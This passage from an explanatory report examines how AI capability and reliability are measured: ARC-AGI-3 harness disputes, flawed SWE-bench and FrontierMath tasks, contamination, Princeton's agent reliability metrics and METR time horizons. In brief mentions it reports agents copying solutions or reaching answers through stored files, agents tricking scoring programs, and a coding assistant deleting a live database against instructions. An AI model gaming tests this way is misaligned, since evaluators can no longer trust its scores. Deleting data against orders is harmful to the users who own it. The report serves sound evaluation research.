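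Calibration usually refers to a system's stated confidence, whereas the proof uses how often the system gives an answer. The same argument also applies to stated confidence. A program could query A for the probability that the program will halt, then run forever if the figure is above 50% and halt otherwise. Any figure A gave would be wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

### What the strict definitions leave open

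Panigrahy and Sharan say their theorem does not rule out systems that are safe, trusted and generally intelligent in looser senses. No one has shown that Astra or any other general-purpose model never makes a false claim, so the theorem does not currently apply to any of them. It also concerns the worst case, and a system that had to abstain on G could still solve a vast number of ordinary problems. Panigrahy and Sharan speculate that programs that call the system judging them may become less far-fetched as AI spreads through software. A coding agent that checks software containing calls to the same model would come close to this, although ordinary software has no reason to do the opposite of what the model predicts.

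The strict definition of human-level reasoning is also much harder to meet than a claim about *most* tasks. The proof does not rule out a system that matches professionals at most cognitive work while making rare mistakes that its users can foresee and bound.

The theorem implies that such a criterion has to allow abstaining, because an accurate system must sometimes output "don't know", even when people can prove the answer. The criterion also has to limit abstaining, because a system that outputs "don't know" to every question never makes a false claim but is useless. A tester should record both how often the system answers and how often its answers are wrong. If one system answers 900 questions out of 1,000 and gets 9 wrong, and another answers 100 and gets 1 wrong, both have an error rate of 1%, but the second leaves people with nine times as many questions to answer themselves.

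## Testing performance without mistaking the score for the ability

A test score depends on more than the model. The software around the model affects it, as do the money spent on each attempt, the quality of the questions and the people chosen for comparison. A tester who wants a score to count for or against a claim of AGI should settle five things before running the test:

1. State which result would count against the claim.
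2. Fix the budget and the harness, the software that connects the model to the test.
3. Audit the test items, including those that models pass.
4. Keep some tasks where neither the model nor its developer can have seen them.
5. Choose the people whose performance will serve as the comparison.

Well-known tests have had problems at each of these steps. Even a well-run test can mislead if it measures something other than the ability it is named for.

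### Whether a test measures what it is named for

A test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the thing it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and intelligence poses the same problem. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a scoring rule. In GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is reasoning in several steps, the task is to answer word problems, and the rule is that the final answer must match the key exactly. A model could fail a problem because it misread the story, or pass because the same problem was in its training data, and in either case the result would be weak evidence about its reasoning.

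For this study, 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers gave uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, and just over half offered any evidence of validity. The percentages are approximate because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The study does not cover the tests of 2026.

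Some threats to validity are hard to spot. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how well a model calculates with larger numbers.

Researchers can look for such problems by comparing scores across tests. Scores on a reasoning test should correlate with scores on other reasoning tests (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 AI benchmarks. If scores on a "reasoning" test correlated more strongly with models' skill at formatting answers than with their scores on other reasoning tests, the test would be mislabeled.

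### The conversation test

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, followed the usual reading of Turing's game. Each interrogator questioned a person and a machine side by side on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online volunteers, and the analysis covered 1,023 games. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from 2025, over the real person in 73% of its games, and Meta's Llama 3.1 in 56%.

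Both models had instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. With a plainer prompt, which told them that they were in a Turing test and gave some background, GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games and Llama 38%. Jones and Bergen argue that the persona does not undermine the result, because every AI system needs some form of instruction. This is a fair defence of the claim that GPT-4.5 can imitate a person, but weaker support for a claim of general ability, because the researchers had worked out which character would convince people after trying five prompts and seven models. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the models may be less able to work out for themselves which character to play.

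Whether GPT-4.5 passed without the persona depends on the threshold. Interrogators identified the plainer version correctly 64% of the time, which is under the 70% maximum Turing predicted. Jones and Bergen used a stricter threshold, a win rate not significantly below the 50% expected from guessing. The plainer version failed among the undergraduates, winning 28% of its games, but passed among the online participants, winning 42% of 76 games. The same 42% over four times as many games would have been a clear failure. A tester who defines a pass as "no significant difference" therefore has to set the number of games as well as the threshold, because a small study makes passing easier.

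Such a pass could also mean the interrogators were not paying attention. Jones and Bergen guarded against this by including ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, which won only 23% of its games. They also repeated the experiment with 15-minute conversations, in which GPT-5, using the same persona, won 59% of its games.

The transcripts help show what the test measures. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they judged a witness to be human because the witness lacked knowledge, their verdicts were among the most accurate. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness, meaning how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person. They deny that tricks explain everything, since a machine that passes has to seem more human than about half the real people it is compared with. Their result is strong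 evidence that a model can replace a stranger in a short chat, but weak evidence that it can match people at other cognitive tasks.

### Astra's two scores on one test

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and plan a route to it, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. On the day OpenAI released Astra, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model on the same set of games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to the harness.

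The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue it. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
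|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The effort setting greatly affects Astra's score in the standard harness but barely affects it in the adapter. Astra scored higher at the lowest setting with the adapter than at the highest setting without it, and cost less to run. Someone who reports Astra's score without naming the harness and the setting could truthfully give a figure as low as 17.5% or as high as 99.9%.

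OpenAI had argued for the adapter's approach five weeks before the launch, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness threw away the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI considers the higher figure closer to what customers get because its own products use both settings.

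ARC Prize replies that the two harnesses serve different purposes. A common interface allows fair comparison between companies, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only the notes it chooses to keep. The dispute is partly about construct validity, specifically whether deciding what to write down is part of the ability being tested. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because human players do not lose their train of thought after each move, but models being compared with each other need to run in the same harness.

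The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many reports, including its own coverage, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though the two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, which produced Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement. The Next Web also reports that Nvidia built a harness in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cleared every level, after scoring 30.2% on the test. If Huang took a full score in a favourable harness as proof of AGI, he would have to call Opus 5 AGI too.

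OpenAI's launch page changed after publication too. The Next Web says that *Fortune* examined archived copies and found five altered figures, and that Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford call it "benchmaxxing" to re-run tests under different conditions until the number improves. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the model version, the harness and the run. That may well be true, but it could not explain a gap of 37 points, and a company that fixed its set-up in advance would have less need for such an explanation.

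OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning that it scores so close to the maximum that the test can no longer measure improvement. ARC Prize said when it launched the test that saturating it would not prove AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI much as Chollet does, to cover any skill that a person can learn, whereas the test's games have fixed rules and definite goals. A perfect score therefore cannot establish that Astra is AGI, although a very low one would have counted against that claim.

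Before launching the test, ARC Prize expected that models would continue to need more actions than people, even in games the models solved. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize reported that its expectation had been wrong.

### Tests that reject right answers and tests that accept wrong ones

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks, each based on a real fault that developers had fixed in public software. A model receives the code and a description of the fault, and it passes if its repair satisfies hidden tests. Three experts checked each task in 2024, but OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it audited. The audit covered only tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts.

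Most of these flaws led the tests to reject correct answers. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details missing from the description. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, so a model that fixed the fault using a function with a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description did not mention. One description covered a single fault, while its tests covered three.

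The 59.4% comes from the tasks that models found hard, and amounts to about 82 of the full 500, or 16%. Choosing tasks this way mostly misses tests that accept wrong answers, because those tests make a model look successful. Auditors also need to examine a sample of the tasks that models passed.

FrontierMath, the mathematics test on which Astra did so well, contained errors. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The June revision, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%. In Tier 4, the hardest part, Epoch corrected or removed 19 of 50 problems. If all 19 errors had caused right answers to be marked wrong, a flawless mathematician would have scored 62% on the old Tier 4. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit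 fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after the revision while rankings stayed broadly similar. The errors had therefore distorted the models' scores more than their rankings.

### What a score of 80.3% can mean when 30% of the tasks are broken

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. In the eight months before OpenAI published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's automated review, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and experienced engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI put the total at about 30%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong about one person's audit of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks lower,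 at 15% to 24%.

A score of 80.3% on 731 tasks is 587 passes and 144 failures. If 30% of the tasks are broken, 219 are unsound and 512 are sound. The result then depends on how the 219 are broken.

Suppose first that all 219 tasks have tests that reject right answers, and that no one can pass them by ordinary good work. The highest honest score would then be 512 out of 731, or 70%. A model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least 75 of the 219, perhaps by guessing the hidden requirement or remembering the original repair.

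If all 219 have tests that accept wrong answers, and the model passed every one without doing the work properly, only 368 of its passes would be on sound tasks. Its true success rate would then be 72% of the 512 sound tasks, which is lower than its score. If the tests instead reject right answers, the true rate could be higher than the score, up to 100% of the sound tasks.

| Broken tasks | Sound tasks | Fewest passes on broken tasks | Possible success rate on sound tasks |
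|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (automated review) | 531 | 56 | 73% to 100% |
| 219 (30%) | 512 | 75 | 72% to 100% |
| 249 (engineers) | 482 | 105 | 70% to 100% |

In the audit, engineers named weak tests, which can accept incomplete repairs, as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, or about 69. The automated review put the figure at 4.1%. Most of the broken tasks therefore tend to reject right answers, although a model can sometimes guess what a vague description leaves out. Scoring the model again on only the sound tasks would give a more accurate score.

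Broken tasks cannot explain the whole rise from 23.3% to 80.3%. The rise represents 417 additional passes, and even if 249 of them were on broken tasks, the other 168 were on sound ones. The models either became much better at programming or had seen more of the answers.

### Keeping tasks unseen

Researchers call it contamination when test material gets into a model's training data. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from public software that developers also use to train models. To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce at least some of the original repairs or descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, recited one task's description and repair, including line numbers, when given only the task's identification code.

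Contamination and over-strict tests can combine to raise a score. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the description. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning referred to the software version that introduced the setting. Its knowledge of the software's history let it pass, while a skilled programmer working only from the description would probably have failed.

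A model can also find an answer during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company Artificial Analysis removed SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

Private tasks are safer, provided that the developer cannot see them either. Epoch has published only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems, but OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to a subset. Results on the problems OpenAI never had access to would be more convincing than one combined score, although its access to the subset does not show that it trained Astra on those problems. Tier 4 has 41 private problems, each worth 2.4 percentage points, so Astra's 97.6% corresponds to a single failure.

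### Which people the system has to match

In an earlier experiment, interrogators spoke to one witness at a time. Jones and Bergen (2024) found in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* that GPT-4 passed for human 54% of the time, while real people passed only 67% of the time. The human rate is a better benchmark than a perfect score, and GPT-4 fell 13 points short of it. Without that benchmark, 54% could be mistaken for parity with people. Only 32.4% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared their results with a human baseline.

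The baseline for ARC-AGI-3 comes from about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize says that people can solve every game, while OpenAI estimates from the game records that the average tester scored 48%. Both can be true, because a game counts as solvable if some people solve it. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it, which excludes people who gave up. Astra's efficiency with the adapter is therefore better than that of a typical successful player, which is a higher standard than a typical person.

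These people would be the wrong comparison for a claim under OpenAI's charter, which concerns economically valuable work. That claim requires comparing the machine with people who do the work for a living, given the same time and tools.

### Testing whole jobs instead of puzzles

In *Improving AGI Evaluation*, Hawkins (2025) argues that the field has relied too much on synthetic puzzles based on intuitions about intelligence. He thinks that because people hope AGI will do whole jobs, testers should examine whether a system can carry out real tasks robustly. He borrows three methods from data scientists, who have to show that a model will work in a bank or an insurance company before anyone uses it.

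In out-of-time testing, the system trains only on material from before a certain date and then tries to produce work that people completed later. Hawkins suggests giving it the sources behind the 2008 paper that introduced Bitcoin and seeing whether it can produce an equivalent design. In group testing, the developer removes a whole category from the training data. The system might then have to write a textbook on a subject it has never seen covered in that language. The last method tests how the system handles uncertainty by having it process documents under rules that occasionally conflict, where it has to ask for more information or refer the case to a manager.

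Hawkins also varies how much help the system gets. In the easiest version of the office task, the system is told which rules may conflict and what to do about them. In the hardest, it is told only to process its inbox according to the job manual. A tester who recorded only the success rate would miss this difference in help, which matters a great deal to a claim that a system can work without supervision.

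The proposal deals directly with memorisation, but to run the Bitcoin test, a developer would have to train a new model only on text that predates the paper. That model would have been trained on much less text than Astra, so its failure would reveal little about Astra. Testers could instead use work that people completed after an existing model's training ended, though they would need a steady supply of new tasks and would have to keep the model from searching the internet for the answers.

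Marking is also difficult. An equivalent of the Bitcoin paper might use a different design, and experts would have to decide whether it solved the same problem. OpenAI says that GDPval, its benchmark of professional tasks, takes a lot of resources because it needs specialists to write the tasks and trained reviewers to mark them. The office task is easier to mark because the tester writes the rules, but that makes it a simulation, and a model may recognise it as one.

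Using real work does not guarantee a valid test either. The tasks in both versions of SWE-bench came from real software projects, and OpenAI traces many of their faults to this origin. The developers had written the descriptions and tests for colleagues who could discuss what was missing. Tests based on work can also give conflicting results. According to The Next Web, Artificial Analysis found that Astra gained about 80 rating points over its predecessor on long knowledge-work tasks but lost roughly as many on tasks weighted by economic value. Hawkins sets no pass mark for his tests and does not specify how many times a system must complete a job for its performance to count as robust.

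## Measuring reliability by running the same task again

A score from a single run does not show whether the system would do as well on the same tasks again. Suppose that two agents, meaning AI models that act through software tools over many steps, each score 80% on a test of 100 tasks. The first always solves the same 80 tasks and fails the other 20, while the second has an 80% chance of solving any task each time it tries. A tester who runs the test only once cannot tell them apart.

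If *p* is the probability that an agent solves a task, its chance of at least one success in five independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, and its chance of five successes is p⁵. Researchers average these chances over all the tasks and call the results pass@5 and pass^5. Another measure, outcome consistency, is the average of (2p − 1)² over the tasks. The value for each task is 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time.

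| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 80% | 80% |
| At least one success in five runs (pass@5) | 0.80 | 0.9997 |
| Five successes in five runs (pass^5) | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

Pass@5 suits a programmer who can try five repairs and keep one that works, but it is the wrong measure for an airline passenger asking for a refund, who gets only one attempt. The steady agent is also easier to manage, because once someone finds the 20 tasks it fails, a person can do those instead.

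### Turning reliability into numbers

The most thorough study of this kind is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, from Princeton University (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers start from the engineering definition of reliability, which is the probability that a system will do its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. They argue that nobody can yet calculate this probability for AI agents, because an agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, which makes it unclear what counts as a failure, and because no one has a fixed list of the requests and conditions an agent will meet. They instead measure four aspects of behaviour that recur in the safety standards of aviation, nuclear power and other industries.

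Consistency gives equal weight to outcomes, actions and resources. The outcome part is the measure in the table, calculated from the share of runs that succeeded, p̂:

C = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ − 1)², summed over the T tasks

The action part compares the types of action the agent took in different runs and their order. The resource part falls as cost, time and the number of tool calls vary more from run to run. Rabanser and colleagues accept that consistency is not always desirable, since a brainstorming tool that produced identical ideas every time would be useless.

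Robustness is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. The researchers changed the conditions in three ways: they made tools fail, altered the format of data such as dates and field names, and reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. If an agent solves 80% of tasks as first worded and 60% after rewording, its prompt robustness is 0.75.

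For predictability, the agent rates its own confidence after each task. Calibration compares the stated confidence with actual success, so that answers given at 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with 0.5 expected from guessing. An agent that reports 70% confidence after every task may be perfectly calibrated on average, but it gives its user no idea which results to check. The overall predictability score combines both properties in a Brier score:

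P = 1 − (1/T) Σ (c − y)²

Here *c* is the stated confidence, and *y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Failing after reporting 90% confidence gives a penalty of 0.81 on that task, compared with 0.01 for succeeding at the same confidence.

Safety is narrower than the word suggests. It covers how often an agent breaks a rule, such as checking a customer's identity, and how much harm the breach could do:

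S = 1 − (probability of a violation) × (average severity of violations)

Severity is 0.25 for a low-level violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and does not include safety.

### Why safety stays out of the average

An agent that behaves perfectly on 99% of tasks and causes a catastrophe on the other 1% has a safety score of 0.99. If it scored 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions, including safety would raise its overall reliability from 0.80 to about 0.85. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat safety as a separate constraint, so that good results elsewhere can't compensate for a rare disaster. They cite a case in which a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

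Separating the score solves only part of the problem, because the safety score is itself an average. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives GPT-5.5 a safety score of 0.96 on a customer-service test. In the same results, the model broke a rule on 6.4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.6, which is above "medium". An airline would learn more from those two figures than from the 0.96, and would also want to know how bad the worst case was.

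### Fifteen models, five runs each

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. Astra was not among the models. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the model acts as an airline's customer-service agent, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings in a database. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

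Each model attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the "temperature", which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero. Results still varied, because servers can round and order their calculations differently between runs. An older model, GPT-4o, wrote five rewordings of each task, with typing errors and abbreviations typical of real users. GPT-4o also judged whether the agents had broken any rules.

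Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over the 24 months. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages the two tests, the 15 models range from 16.7% to 80.0% in accuracy but only from 0.69 to 0.87 in overall reliability. The most accurate model ranks third for reliability, and its discrimination score is 0.54, which means its confidence hardly distinguishes its successes from its failures.

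Comparing OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, with its GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, shows which parts improved. The τ-bench figures for GPT-5.2 come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and the GAIA figures for both models come from Princeton's *Benchmark* page on GAIA.

| | GAIA: GPT-5.2 | GAIA: GPT-5.5 | τ-bench: GPT-5.2 | τ-bench: GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
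| Accuracy | 33.2% | 62.8% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Overall reliability | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Accuracy on GAIA nearly doubled, while outcome consistency barely moved. GPT-5.5's consistency was 0.60, an average loss of 0.40 points per question. With five runs, a question loses 0.64 points if the results split 4–1 and 0.96 if they split 3–2, so GPT-5.5 had mixed results on between 42% and 63% of the questions. A user who asked it one of those questions twice could easily get one right answer and one wrong one.

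Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration clearly improved across generations, and that recent models broke fewer rules. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The agents tended to choose the same types of action from run to run but in a different order. Their use of computing resources also varied widely, especially on GAIA, which would make costs hard to predict.

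Most models scored close to the maximum when tools failed or data changed format, but the tool-failure test seems to have been gentle. It introduced faults into 20% of the agent's tool calls. According to the study's pseudocode, each faulty call then had up to three chances to recover, with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only 10.5% of the faults would remain after all three, so an agent would meet a lasting failure in about two calls in a hundred. High scores on this test are therefore weak evidence of how an agent would cope with a long outage.

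### How far the scores depend on accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of raw accuracy, but two of them partly depend on it. An agent that fails every time scores well on outcome consistency. On GAIA, a model with 12.9% accuracy and another with 79.2% both have an outcome consistency of 0.84. A model that improves from solving almost nothing to almost everything may pass through a middle stage of mixed results, so its consistency can fall before it rises again. This could explain some of the flat trend. It may also help explain why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, which the researchers attribute to larger models having more ways of solving a task.

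The predictability score has the opposite bias, because it tends to rise with accuracy above 50%. Suppose an agent reports its average success rate, *a*, as its confidence after every task. Its Brier-based score will be 1 − a(1 − a), which is 0.84 for an agent with GPT-5.5's accuracy on τ-bench. GPT-5.5 itself scored 0.84, so its task-by-task judgements added almost nothing to the score it could have got by repeating one number. It still improved on GPT-5.2, which scored 0.70 when repeating its average success rate would have scored 0.76.

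Running each task five times also makes an erratic agent look more consistent than it is. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every run should have an outcome consistency of 0, but some of its tasks would come out 4–1 or 5–0 by chance, and it would score 0.2 on average. The erratic agent with an 80% success rate would score about 0.49 instead of 0.36. An earlier version of the study used a formula that erred in the opposite direction, giving zero to any task on which the runs disagreed at all. Princeton corrected it after four readers reported the mistake, so figures from the earlier version cannot be compared with these.

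GPT-5.5's low consistency on GAIA is still real, since its score implies mixed results on at least 42% of questions. The problem arises when comparing models of very different accuracy. A tester can avoid it by reporting the shares of tasks that a model always, sometimes and never solves, alongside pass^5.

The study has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Its two tests cover a small part of what agents do, and each model ran in only one harness per test. GPT-4o may have misjudged some rule violations. Setting the temperature to zero may have made the agents look more consistent than they would in normal use. The study also left out deliberate attacks. While revising it, the researchers found that agents could reach GAIA's answers through a stored file and online copies of the test, and blocked both routes before publishing the final results.

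### Would enough capability make reliability measures redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that accuracy guarantees reliability only when it is perfect. An agent that solves every task on every run is perfectly consistent, and it could be perfectly calibrated by always reporting 100% confidence. But today's agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep introducing harder tests as the old ones become easy. When accuracy is below 100%, two agents with the same score can fail in very different ways.

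For a given average accuracy *a*, the share of tasks that an agent can be expected to solve five times out of five (pass^5) can be as low as a⁵, if every task has the same chance of failure, or as high as *a*, if the agent always fails the same tasks. That range is 33% to 80% at 80% accuracy, 77% to 95% at 95% accuracy, and 95% to 99% at 99% accuracy. The objection gets stronger as accuracy rises, but even at 95% someone who wants dependable results would need to know where in the range the agent falls. High accuracy on the original wording also doesn't guarantee high accuracy when the tasks are reworded.

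The need for separate measures depends on who acts on the output. A programmer who reviews an assistant's suggestions can discard the bad ones, but when a customer-service agent issues refunds without review, its mistakes take effect immediately. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant but would be unacceptable working alone.

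### How success falls as tasks get longer

Repeated runs can also show how success depends on the length of a task. METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do on their own, introduced the time horizon for this purpose in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, at which an agent has an even chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation now estimates it:

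1. Skilled contractors attempt tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, and uses estimates where it lacks measured times.
2. The agent attempts each task six times.
3. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work, and correct the scores.
4. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate against human working time, and reads off where it crosses 50% or 80%.

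The curve is logistic, and as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, it uses the logarithm of the human time. One can write it as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, P is one half whatever the value of β. Two agents can therefore have the same 50% horizon and very different 80% horizons.

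The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish them faster. The horizon doesn't show that an agent can do anything a professional does in two hours, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and its contractors lack the background knowledge of someone who already works on a project. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

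An agent with a 50% success rate might succeed every time on half the tasks, half the time on every task, or something in between. METR looked at how OpenAI's GPT-5 did on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, around the model's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so it succeeded at least once on about two-thirds.

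### The gap between 50% and 80%

In a forum note on METR's results, the commenter tdko gives GPT-5 an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. The previous record was 20 minutes, shared by OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. A firm that could tolerate one failure in five would have to give GPT-5 much shorter jobs than its 50% horizon suggests, and few firms would accept even that failure rate in unsupervised work.

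The gap seems wider still for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. METR (2026) put the model's 50% horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes. According to the philosopher Toby Ord, its 80% horizon was no better than average. The model had become much better at long tasks without becoming correspondingly more reliable on short ones.

METR's tasks are barely long enough to measure the strongest models. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set METR released in January take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of these. An 80% horizon for such a model would fall among shorter tasks, where the evidence is better. It would also be more useful to anyone deciding what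 work to give the model.

### A constant rate of failure

If an agent fails at a constant rate throughout a task, one measured horizon is enough to calculate the others. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. Forethought's version of the paper gives a reason to expect this. A task may require a series of steps, and a mistake at any step can end the attempt.

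Let λ be the failure rate per minute of human time. The chance of getting through *t* minutes without failing is then

S(t) = e^(−λt)

The 50% horizon, T₅₀, is the time at which S equals one half, so T₅₀ = ln 2 / λ. It works like the half-life of a radioactive substance: the chance of success is 50% for a task of length T₅₀, 25% for one twice as long and 12.5% for one three times as long. To find the horizon for any other success rate *q*, set S(t) equal to *q* and solve for *t*:

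T_q = T₅₀ × ln(1/q) / ln 2

For 80% the multiplier is 0.32, and for 99% it is 0.0145, or about 1/69. One can check the second figure with a series of one-minute steps. If an agent has a 99% chance of completing each step, its chance of completing 69 in a row is 0.99⁶⁹, or almost exactly one half. An agent with a 50% horizon of 69 minutes would therefore have a 99% horizon of one minute.

The measured 80% horizons are shorter than this model predicts:

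| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 28 minutes | 20 minutes |

The table uses METR's original estimates from 2025. On the same basis, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, so the model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. That is hard to reconcile with an average performance, unless the average had risen several-fold within a few months.

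Part of the discrepancy may come from METR's method. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which tdko reports cut some recent 50% horizons by 10% to 20% and slightly raised the 80% horizons. A 20% cut would lower the prediction for GPT-5 to 35 minutes, still well above the measured 25 minutes. The prediction for o3 would fall to 24 minutes, too close to the measured 20 to count against the constant rate.

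### Why Ord withdrew the model

Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve. This adds one parameter, *k*, to the constant-rate formula:

S(t) = e^(−(λt)^k)

If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant. If *k* is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent becomes less likely to fail in each further minute it survives. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Ord writes in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that this persuaded him because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would have proved little, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

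The declining failure rate could reflect differences in difficulty between tasks rather than agents becoming less likely to fail as they work. METR compares different tasks, and even those of the same length vary in difficulty. If some are easy for an agent and others nearly impossible, the hard ones cause failures even at short lengths, while the easy ones keep the success rate up at long lengths. The combined failure rate can then fall even if the rate on each task is constant. GPT-5's split between tasks it always solves and tasks it never solves fits this explanation.

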